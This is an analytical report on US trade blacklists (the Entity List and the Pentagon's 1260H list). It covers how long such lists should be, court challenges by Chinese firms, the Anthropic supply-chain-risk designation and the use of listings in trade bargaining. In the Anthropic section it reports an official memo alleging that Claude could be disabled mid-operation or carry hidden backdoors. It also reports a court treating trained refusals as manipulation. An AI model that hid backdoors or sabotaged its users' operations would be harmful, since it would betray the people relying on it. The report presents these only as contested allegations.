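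The results for American suppliers carry over better, at least in direction. A chip company that loses a big AI customer faces the same problem as the suppliers in the study. But AI chips were in such short supply in 2026 that another buyer may have taken that customer's chips within weeks, which was not true of most of the goods Crosignani and colleagues studied.

### What one more name is worth

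The value of adding a name can be written as a short formula:

value = (p × H × s) − (screening + lost sales + error)

Here p is the chance that the organisation is a real target, H is the harm it could do in a year, and s is the share of restricted supplies that it cannot replace. Screening is what exporters spend to check one more name, and lost sales are the profit that suppliers give up. The cost of error is the chance that the organisation is innocent multiplied by the damage a listing would do to it and its customers.

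The table applies the formula to two imaginary organisations. All the numbers are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars over one year.

| | Large AI developer | Small chip reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is a real target (p) | 80% | 70% |
| Harm it could do (H) | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of supply that cannot be replaced (s) | 20% | 10% |
| **Benefit (p × H × s)** | **320** | **7** |
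| Screening | 1 | 1 |
| Lost sales | 100 | 1 |
| Error | 20% × 300 = 60 | 30% × 10 = 3 |
| **Net value** | **159** | **2** |

Both names are worth adding, though the reseller only barely. For a reseller, s has to describe its customers, because the harm comes from whoever uses the chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS says it is now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made. That could stop Megaspeed's own supply almost completely, but its customers can look for another reseller. In the example, 10 per cent means they need about five weeks to find one. If they needed less than 26 days, the listing would cost more than it achieved. If they needed six months, it would be worth about 30 million dollars.

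The net value of listing the developer depends heavily on the rules already in force. Suppose a class rule already blocks most of the chips it wants, so that a listing denies it only another 5 per cent of its supply. The benefit falls from 320 to 80. Lost sales fall too, say from 100 to 25, because suppliers had already lost the rest. The net value is then −6. This may be close to Zhipu's situation.

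The estimate of harm is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can put a reliable price on a better weapon or a stolen secret. Someone who thinks the developer could do ten times as much harm will want to list it in either case. The formula also assumes that a fifth less supply means a fifth less harm, but a developer might instead finish the same dangerous model a few months late, or give up a civilian product and continue its military work. Finally, the formula leaves out the harm to unlisted customers whom nervous suppliers drop.

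### A few developers and many resellers

Training a leading model takes scarce engineers, huge computing power and a lot of money, so few organisations can do it. CNAS assessed seven Chinese developers, and a list of a dozen names would probably cover every Chinese company near the frontier. If officials restrict one of them effectively, another company cannot take its place within weeks.

Yet the long US lists do not cover all seven of these companies. Zhipu is on the Entity List. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which Fortune (2026) describes as three of China's most prominent AI champions, are on the 1260H list. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were on neither list in early December 2026. The lists have room for all three, though there may be good reasons to leave them off.

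Resellers are different, because one can take over another's sales. Suppose 20 resellers each sell 100 servers a month to hidden buyers and could each sell 125. If officials list four of them, the other 16 can sell 2,000 servers a month, as many as all 20 sold before. Listing those four causes only a short delay. Listing a fifth cuts supply by 125 servers a month until someone opens a new company.

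How quickly officials list each new front company therefore matters more than how many names they have already added. Suppose smugglers set up three front companies a month and officials need 24 months to list each one, about as long as they took to list Megaspeed. At any time, 72 unlisted fronts are in business. If officials needed only six months, there would be 18. The list grows by 36 names a year in both cases, so its length is no guide to how well it works.

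### The case for a short list

Officials can investigate a short list properly, explain each entry and check every year that it still belongs there. They cannot do this with 3,300 names, because reviewing ten a week would take more than six years. The CSIS report that the Hinrich Foundation summarises recommended restarting the annual review so that BIS could remove names and tighten the list.

A short list also makes it clearer to sellers who is not on it. The New York Fed results suggest that suppliers treat each listing as a warning about other Chinese customers, and they have more reason to do so when BIS adds names every few weeks and barely explains why. Being listed also has more consequences than it used to. For instance, WilmerHale notes that the Pentagon now restricts contracts with companies whose lobbyists also work for firms on the 1260H list.

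Other governments also respond to added names. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon expanded the 1260H list, China imposed export and procurement restrictions on 56 American organisations. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the restrictions as a likely response to the expansion. A government that adds dozens of car makers, solar firms and subsidiaries to its list may provoke restrictions on companies it cares about more.

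### The case for a long list

The number of names should match the number of targets, and there are thousands of middlemen. More than a third of the listings that Lei and colleagues classified were for evasion or helping with supply, the largest category they found. Such companies are hard to track. According to CSIS, BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company took new and seemingly unrelated names.

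A longer list also adds little burden in some ways. Software can compare a customer with 3,000 names almost as fast as with 30, although more names produce more false matches for staff to check. Listing a shell company that has already closed does little harm. Every listing forces a network to register another company, open bank accounts and win the trust of new suppliers. An honest seller cannot be expected to recognise a front company that the government knows about but has not named.

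The argument for a long list is strong for resellers but weak for developers, so the two need different policies on length. A short list works for developers, with a published reason for each name and a yearly review. A list of resellers has to be long and change quickly. Its entries could lapse after a few years unless officials renew them, so that the list doesn't fill up with defunct companies.

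A class rule would work better than a list for large orders of AI chips, but much worse for the ordinary electronics that Tenco wanted, because it would hold up a vast amount of harmless trade. An ownership rule falls between a list and a class rule in breadth. CSIS cites an estimate that the suspended Affiliates Rule would cover 20,000 companies in China alone, far more than BIS could list by name. Lowe proposes that the White House or Congress set a threshold for each sector at which broader controls would replace a list. For chip resellers, a useful threshold would be the point at which new front companies appear faster than officials can name them.

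## How a wrongly named organisation can challenge its listing

The faster officials add names to a list, the more often they will name a company by mistake. That company can petition the agency that listed it, negotiate its removal or sue. Its chances of success depend heavily on which list it is on.

| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the listing | None | The Pentagon must give it, under an appeal ruling of August 2026 |
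| Reasons | A short public statement | A short justification for each company, which Congress has required since December 2024 |
| Evidence that stays secret | Usually everything behind the public statement | Classified evidence, which a judge may read without showing it to the company |
| Who decides on removal | Four departments, unanimously | The Pentagon, which revises the list at least once a year |
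| What a court will examine | Whether BIS clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution | Also whether the reasons and evidence are adequate |

### Petitions and negotiated removals

A company on the Entity List can write to the End-User Review Committee to argue that it does not belong there. It has to guess which evidence to rebut, because it has seen only the public statement. BIS tells the company the committee's decision, which the company cannot appeal within the department. Moloney criticises the long delays in this process and proposes that BIS adopt a more realistic official timetable for removals.

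A petition seems to have a better chance if the company can offer to change something. In February 2024 BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian network technology company, because its products had helped the Egyptian government monitor and censor the internet. BIS removed it that October, after Sandvine had left dozens of countries and reorganised its business. A wrongly listed company has no misconduct to stop, so it may have less to bargain with than one that did what officials accuse it of and is willing to stop.

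Companies also petition the Pentagon to remove them from its list. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, did so after the Pentagon listed it in October 2022. The Pentagon refused and listed it again in January 2024. DJI later complained in court that officials had ignored important evidence it had sent them, according to the law firm White & Case.

A lawsuit can end in removal without a judgment. In May 2021, the chip maker GOWIN Semiconductor sued over an earlier Pentagon list. It dropped the case after the US government left it off a revised list the next month.

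### Why an Entity List entry is harder to fight in court

The Administrative Procedure Act lets US courts overturn a federal agency's decision if the agency explained it badly or lacked the evidence for it. Companies on the 1260H list can use this law, but Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from it. A company on the Entity List must instead show that BIS clearly went beyond the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

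The first argument is very hard to win because those powers are so broad. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over alleged forced labour, tried it, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

Foreign companies often cannot use the second argument, since a company with no presence in the United States generally cannot claim constitutional rights there. Companies on the 1260H list are in a better position because that list covers only companies that operate in the United States. Alibaba will therefore probably find it harder to overturn the listing of its subsidiary Apex than its own 1260H listing.

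### Xiaomi and Luokung: weak evidence in 2021

Two Chinese companies won early court rulings against their listing on a predecessor of the 1260H list. A 1998 law required the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies", but the Pentagon named none until June 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from buying shares in the listed companies. *Alternate Realities* (Hawes and Li, 2023) describes how the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung challenged their listings. Judge Rudolph Contreras granted a preliminary injunction to Xiaomi in March 2021 and another to Luokung in May.

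The Pentagon had two main pieces of evidence against Xiaomi. The company's 2019 annual report showed that it was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon called essential to modern military operations. A Chinese ministry had also given Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" award.

Contreras found neither the investment in 5G and AI nor the award a convincing reason for the listing. A phone maker has to invest in both technologies to keep up with its competitors. If such investment were enough, he reasoned, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company whose technology also had military uses, and perhaps even American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The award had gone to entrepreneurs in many civilian industries.

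The evidence against Luokung came from its website and press articles. The company designed technology with potential military uses and had announced agreements with Chinese government bodies and Huawei. Contreras concluded that Luokung might at most supply organisations with ties to the Chinese state, as Apple does.

The cases also depended on the meaning of "affiliated". The Pentagon used a dictionary definition, under which a company could be affiliated with the Chinese state if the two had a common purpose. Contreras preferred the usual legal definition, which requires one organisation to control the other or a third to control both. He was also sceptical that the listings were vital to national security, because the Pentagon had not used the law for two decades.

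The Pentagon had also been careless with names. It misspelled Luokung's for two months and listed one entry as just "Huawei", which is not the full name of any of that group's dozens of companies. When the Biden administration replaced the list in June 2021, it left off 15 companies, including Xiaomi and Luokung.

These rulings protect companies less than they used to, because Congress has since widened the definition of a Chinese military company. A 2024 amendment allows a company to be listed because Beijing has named it a "Single Champion", a title for leading manufacturers. Lei's personal award would still not qualify, but official recognition of a civilian business can now legally count as a military tie.

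### DJI: secret reasons and a low standard of proof

The Pentagon listed DJI again in January 2025 and gave it a report explaining why. Officials had blacked out every word on how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The readable part stated that a planning agency with military links had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and that the title brought tax breaks and subsidies.

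Garcia (2026) gave the appeals court's unanimous decision in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* on 14 August. The court accepted an inference that DJI was receiving benefits, drawn from a news article about what the 1,636 recognised centres receive, because the law requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. DJI also named Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell as companies with the same recognition that the Pentagon had not listed. The court replied that officials do not have to investigate every similar company before they list one.

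DJI won its argument about the blacked-out reasons. The lower court had upheld the listing without reading them, relying instead on arguments from the Pentagon's lawyers and on other parts of the report. The appeals court ruled that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave. It sent the case back to the lower court, which can now read the secret version and decide whether DJI or its lawyers, one of whom already has a top-secret clearance, may see any of it.

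### Hesai: a right to be warned

Four days later, the same court gave Hesai, the Chinese maker of laser sensors, a bigger victory. The Pentagon had listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued in May. Government lawyers concluded they could not win, according to a Financial Times report cited by Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Hesai's lawyer, James Tysse, said in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the Pentagon removed the company in October and relisted it on new grounds a few hours later. A judge upheld the second listing in July 2025.

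The main question in the appeal was whether the Pentagon should have warned Hesai before listing it. Under US law, damage to someone's reputation creates a right to a hearing only when combined with the loss of a legal right. In the leading case, from 1971, a Wisconsin police chief had put up notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a woman he considered a problem drinker, and the Supreme Court ruled that she should have had a chance to object. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the same reasoning, since the label "Chinese military company" hurts a company's reputation and federal law bars listed companies from certain contracts, grants and loans.

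Before listing a company, the Pentagon must now notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing. The Pentagon argued that Hesai had not identified anything it could have submitted to change the outcome. The court would not assume that a reply would have made no difference, because Hesai had no chance to answer the new evidence.

DJI had also complained that it received no warning, but it lost that claim. It argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to believe of the market leader. It did not properly argue that it had lost the right to compete for contracts, the argument that won Hesai's case.

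Tysse thinks the ruling could affect similar government lists. The Entity List restricts what others may sell to a named company, so it resembles the Wisconsin notices more closely than the 1260H list does. A listed company with a substantial American business might therefore try the same argument against BIS.

Both companies remain on the list. The Pentagon included them in its June 2026 update, and the court later left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure.

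### WuXi's injunction and Alibaba's narrower one

WuXi AppTec, the Chinese research company that was added to the 1260H list in June 2026, won faster. On 7 August Judge James Boasberg stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. He compared the label to a scarlet letter that warns others to keep away (*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that, despite the injunction, the government can still restrict WuXi as a biotechnology company of concern by other routes.

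Alibaba has won a much smaller victory. It sued in June 2026, after the Pentagon put it on the 1260H list, and on 26 October a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against a related restriction on lobbying. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, the Pentagon may not deny a company a contract because it, its parent or its subsidiaries use a firm that also lobbies for Alibaba. Alibaba can therefore keep lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors. The judge did not remove Alibaba from the list, and its challenge to the listing continues.

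### Anthropic: a naming power used in a domestic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon also used a naming power against Anthropic, an American AI developer with a Pentagon agreement worth up to US$200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

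Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the procurement code covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" certain information technology.

Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that the company had insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, and become increasingly hostile in the press.

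The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to the first designation, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, citing the Hesai decision, ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

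The government no longer argued that Anthropic could alter a model already in military use, and it conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company. The government's conduct had also been inconsistent. In February, Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

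Anthropic lost its challenge to the second designation on 25 September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The court had refused to suspend the designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly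 enforces its own restrictions (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

The second designation therefore remains in force for Pentagon work, though it does not bar Anthropic from working for the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

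The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that it cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. As Lin noted, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without naming anyone, but a formal exclusion also removes Claude from the products contractors build with it. This supports a narrow exclusion, but not a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors or the use of a law about adversaries.

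The appeal ruling could also affect other American suppliers. The technology industry group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, a developer could be at risk whenever the Pentagon considers those refusals an obstacle, even if the developer has disclosed them.

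Anthropic could make the government produce its records, and Lin used them to compare the official reasons with what officials were writing to the company at the same time. A company on the Entity List can rarely obtain such records, so it would find it much harder to show that officials listed it for a bad reason.

### What a wrong name costs

A wrong listing can do lasting damage even if the company goes to court. Hesai was still on the list when it won its appeal, 27 months after it sued. Its lawyer says the listing hurt its share price and put a planned American factory at risk, and DJI's lawyer says his client lost contracts and recruits. Both lawyers have an interest in stressing the harm. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked about its designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US drug regulator.

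Wrong listings also make correct ones less believable. A foreign government that remembers how weak the evidence against Xiaomi was has reason to doubt the listing of the next Chinese company, especially if officials give little explanation. Hawes and Li argue that arbitrary listings help Beijing portray the United States as hypocritical for demanding that China respect the rule of law. The court rulings partly rebut that charge, since American judges have repeatedly ruled for Chinese companies over their own government, but the rebuttal is less persuasive when a company wins and stays on the list.

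In a brief to the court in the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Officials need those experts to speak frankly, including about which foreign developers to list.

### Would a warning let targets stockpile?

Officials can object that a company given prior notice of its listing will stock up before the listing takes effect. In a hypothetical case, if a developer normally buys 100 servers a month and its suppliers could deliver 300, a month's warning would let it buy 200 extra servers, enough for two months at its usual rate.

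This worry makes sense for the Entity List, which restricts what a company can buy, but little sense for the 1260H list or Anthropic's designation, which restrict what a company can sell to the government. The Pentagon cannot lose much by warning a supplier, because it decides whether to sign another contract.

In the Hesai case, the Pentagon also argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ties to the Chinese state by moving assets into new firms or concealing its owners. The court wanted specific reasons to think that Hesai would do this. Hesai's shares trade publicly in New York, and it had already been on the list, so it would have learned little from a warning. The court allowed for exceptions to advance notice when officials can show a particular need for speed, citing the seizure of a yacht that its owner could have sailed away after a warning.

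AI chips are easier to move than a yacht, so in many cases BIS could probably justify listing an organisation without warning it first. But some targets already know that they are under investigation. Officials investigated Megaspeed for about two years before BIS listed it, and the company could have stockpiled chips during that time. For Chinese developers, class rules already restrict the most advanced chips, so a warning would mainly help them stockpile ordinary hardware.

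Even where the risk is real, it justifies delaying a hearing but not denying one. BIS could impose a temporary licence requirement on the day it notifies a company, leaving no time to stockpile. It could then give the company the unclassified evidence and decide within, say, 60 days whether to make the listing permanent. An innocent company would still lose some sales and customers, but it could clear its name in two months instead of several years.

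### Four safeguards against error

| Safeguard | Errors it is best at correcting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Mistakes that the company can disprove | Officials can write one vague sentence and keep the rest secret |
| Expiry dates | Entries that are out of date | A real target may come off because officials are busy or divided |
| Periodic review | Entries that new facts have overtaken | Officials are judging their own earlier decision |
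| Independent reviewer | Mistakes hidden in secret evidence | The reviewer needs security clearance, staff and real power |

Publishing the reasons for a listing is the easiest of these measures. Anyone who had read the Pentagon's case against Xiaomi could have seen how weak it was, and officials might not have relied on it if they had expected to publish it. Since the 2024 amendment, the Pentagon has had to give a justification for each company it lists, but a justification that rests on an undefined phrase such as "indirectly affiliated" gives the company little to disprove.

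Periodic review has a poor record when the officials who made the listings also review them. The Pentagon revises the 1260H list every year, and it has repeatedly relisted DJI and Hesai. A new list can also complicate a pending lawsuit. While judges were still considering the two companies' appeals, the Pentagon published a new list with new reasons, so the court first had to decide whether the old listings still mattered.

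An expiry date is stronger than a review because the name comes off unless officials act. It would also weaken the Entity List's unanimity rule. Suppose an entry is out of date and each of the four departments independently has a 70 per cent chance of recognising this. All four would agree to remove it only about 24 per cent of the time. If the entry instead lapsed unless at least three departments voted to renew it, it would come off about 92 per cent of the time. However, entries for real targets could lapse too. An entry that each department had an 80 per cent chance of supporting would still expire about 18 per cent of the time.

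Morrison Foerster notes that the Pentagon's duty to publish the 1260H list ends after 2030. That is a deadline for Congress to reconsider the whole list, and it does not help a company listed by mistake in 2026.

An independent reviewer would help most when the important evidence is secret, as in DJI's case. Since 2010, an ombudsperson has examined each request for removal from the United Nations sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless all members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the matter to the Security Council. This is almost the reverse of the Entity List's unanimity rule. A US reviewer with the same power would have to read intelligence reports, and BIS would probably resist letting an outsider overrule it. Even if the reviewer could only make recommendations, officials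 would have to defend their evidence to someone who had seen it.

Prior notice might have prevented one error in the Anthropic case. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the company's technology works, and that Anthropic could easily have explained it. But she also found that the purpose was to punish the company for its criticism. If so, explaining the technology would not have changed the decision, and only someone outside the Pentagon could have stopped it.

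## How delay, bargaining and uneven listing affect credibility

Officials can also weaken a list by leaving off organisations they have already decided to name. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the US government was keeping DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies off the Entity List, although the End-User Review Committee had approved listings in 2025. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said the Trump administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). Since late 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had reportedly tried to avoid listing Chinese companies.

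At least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models. Officials had also identified several Chinese companies over Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025, and dozens more that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but did not list any of these either. One of the sources thought the obscure names mattered most. An American supplier has heard of DeepSeek and can form its own view of it, but the list may be its only warning about a small trader in drone parts.

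A department that disagrees with a committee decision is meant to appeal. The Commerce Department can get the same result by not publishing the decision, and the public finds out only if someone talks to a reporter. BIS may have warned some exporters privately by letter, as its rules allow, but it has not said so.

### Thirteen months without a new name

CSIS calculates that BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. BIS added none from October 2025 until 23 November 2026. At the earlier pace, it would have published about 11 batches in those 13 months. By late June 2026, the gap was already the longest since 2008.

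Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which the player has to keep hitting. He thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". BIS did not explain the pause, but replied that it uses many tools every day, including the Entity List, to combat "bad actors". That may well be true, because the existing entries still bound exporters and BIS kept punishing violations, but enforcing old entries does not warn anyone about new front companies.

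The pause ended under political pressure. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not listed Megaspeed, and ten days later BIS listed it. Megaspeed was already in the headlines because of a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and one of its former executives. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the department still had to explain "why this took so long", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case. The investigation of Megaspeed may simply have progressed far enough for officials to act, but the public explanation is too short for outsiders to tell whether officials chose the date because of evidence or embarrassment.

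Companies that face similar accusations have received different treatment. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation. The allegations against DeepSeek are at least as serious. A senior State Department official said that it had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Yet only Zhipu needs a licence to buy an ordinary American server. The most obvious difference between the two is that Zhipu was listed before the trade truce. BIS has not listed CXMT either, although the Pentagon already calls it a Chinese military company.

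The terms of an entry can be just as uneven. Megaspeed's entry lacks footnote 4. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, noted that the Commerce Department had previously applied that footnote to Chinese companies it listed over access to AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought the omission could be an oversight or deliberate. BIS could have explained it with one sentence in its notice.

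### Trading the Affiliates Rule for rare earths

The politics of the Affiliates Rule were public. Ten days after the rule took effect in September 2025, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. China mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 per cent. The controls also covered some goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths.

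Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bessent said that day that the United States would suspend its rule for a year "in return for" a suspension of the Chinese controls (Kharon, 2025), and China's commerce ministry described the same exchange. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension alongside lower tariffs and a Chinese promise to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year.

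Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* (2025) notes that many observers saw the suspension as a break with past practice, because the two leaders had bargained over a published BIS rule that was not specific to China. The suspension applied worldwide, so subsidiaries of listed Russian companies also benefited unless other sanctions covered them, although Russia had given nothing in return.

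The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) took this wording as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool. It was proved right on 24 September 2026, when Bessent announced that the two countries had extended their truce to 10 January 2027 and that the rule's suspension would be extended too, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China extended its pause on new rare earth controls to the same date, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

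Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for extending the suspension and did not consider the comments on the rule. So exporters still do not know whether they will have to trace their customers' owners from mid-January 2027. That depends on trade talks in which they have no part, and a company that buys ownership software now may not end up needing it.

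It is unclear which side gained more from the exchange. Each suspended a measure that was only weeks old, so in principle both returned to their positions of September 2025. The White House said China would also issue general licences that would in effect remove the controls it had imposed since 2023, but China did not mention this in its statement. Lianhe Zaobao reported that a year later American negotiators were still pressing China to deliver the rare earths it had promised.

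### The July 2026 threat over distillation

In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Bessent then warned Chinese companies on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, said legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

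Bessent's threat was better than most because it told developers roughly what to stop doing. But he did not say how much distillation counts as industrial-scale, and he set no deadline. His department can impose financial sanctions, but it takes part in only some Entity List decisions. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Moonshot denied that distillation explained its model's performance.

Singh reports in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that BIS opened an investigation that month into whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. By early December, more than four months after the threat, BIS had not listed any developer for distillation.

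The US government did sanction five Chinese companies on 19 October, but over a different kind of theft. All five had links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded and which, according to the State Department, he claimed could replicate Google's AI infrastructure. The others were MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said Chinese AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

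The legal basis for the US sanctions on five Chinese companies was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (洪, *美國以竊密為由制裁5華企 中國商務部促糾正否則反制*). The act requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens US security, foreign policy or the economy. The government had first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026).

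In Ding's case, officials could rely on a criminal trial. A jury convicted him in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, although the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and the Justice Department is appealing. No court has made such a finding about distillation. It would also be harder to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets, since the developer sells them to anyone with an account.

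Chinese developers came under more pressure in November, when the class rule on rented computing power took effect. But that rule applies to them whether or not they distil American models, so it gives them no reason to stop distilling.

### When the threat of a listing deters

Consider a developer that is deciding whether to distil an American model without permission. It might be listed even if it behaves well, and it might escape even if it does not. The threat deters it only if misbehaving raises the chance of a listing by enough:

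(chance if it offends − chance if it complies) × cost of a listing > gain from offending

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would lose 100 from being listed and gain 30 from distillation. The threat of listing then deters distillation only if distilling raises the chance of being listed by more than 30 percentage points.

| | Chance if it offends | Chance if it complies | Extra expected cost of offending | Does this exceed the gain of 30? |
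|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-aimed list | 60% | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Over-broad list | 60% | 40% | 20 | No |
| Under-inclusive list | 30% | 10% | 20 | No |
| Well-aimed list, half the names withheld | 30% | 5% | 25 | No |

The over-broad list catches as many offenders as the well-aimed one, but it fails because it also catches so many innocent companies that good behaviour does little to keep a company off it. A Chinese developer that expects to be listed for being large and successful has little reason to forgo the 30 it would gain by offending.

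In the last row, which resembles what Reuters described, officials choose the right names but publish only half of them. Publishing fewer names also spares some innocent companies, but the threat still fails. For it to work with these numbers, officials would have to publish more than 60 per cent of the names they approve.

Delay has a similar effect. If a listing comes only after the developer has trained and released its model, the developer may lose 50 instead of 100. Even the well-aimed list then adds an expected loss of only 25. A developer may also hope that a trade deal will end its listing early, which lowers the expected loss further.

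The calculation leaves out a lot. Developers don't know these percentages and have to guess them from what happened to others. More than nine months after Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of them has been listed. The gain from distillation may also be far above 30 for a company trying to catch up with the best models. At 70, even the well-aimed list would fail to deter it. Besides deterring, a list denies supplies to the companies it names. An over-broad list can still do that, but an unpublished listing can't unless BIS has warned suppliers privately.

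### Does holding a listing back create leverage?

The best argument for delay is that officials have more leverage when they threaten to list a developer than after they list it. Just Security argues that a President who may impose sanctions can postpone them, attach conditions or use them in talks, while a law that made them automatic would rule out all three. If a developer verifiably stops distilling, officials can reward it by not listing it. Once they have listed it, they have less to offer, especially because a single department can block its removal.

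Bargaining with a whole country can also serve security directly. A shortage of rare earths would have hurt American makers of chips and weapons. The officials who suspended the Affiliates Rule could reasonably think that those supplies mattered more, for a year, than closing a gap that had existed since 1997. Governments often negotiate over security measures, as they do in arms control treaties. The rule's text also survives, so the United States can bring it back if China breaks the deal.

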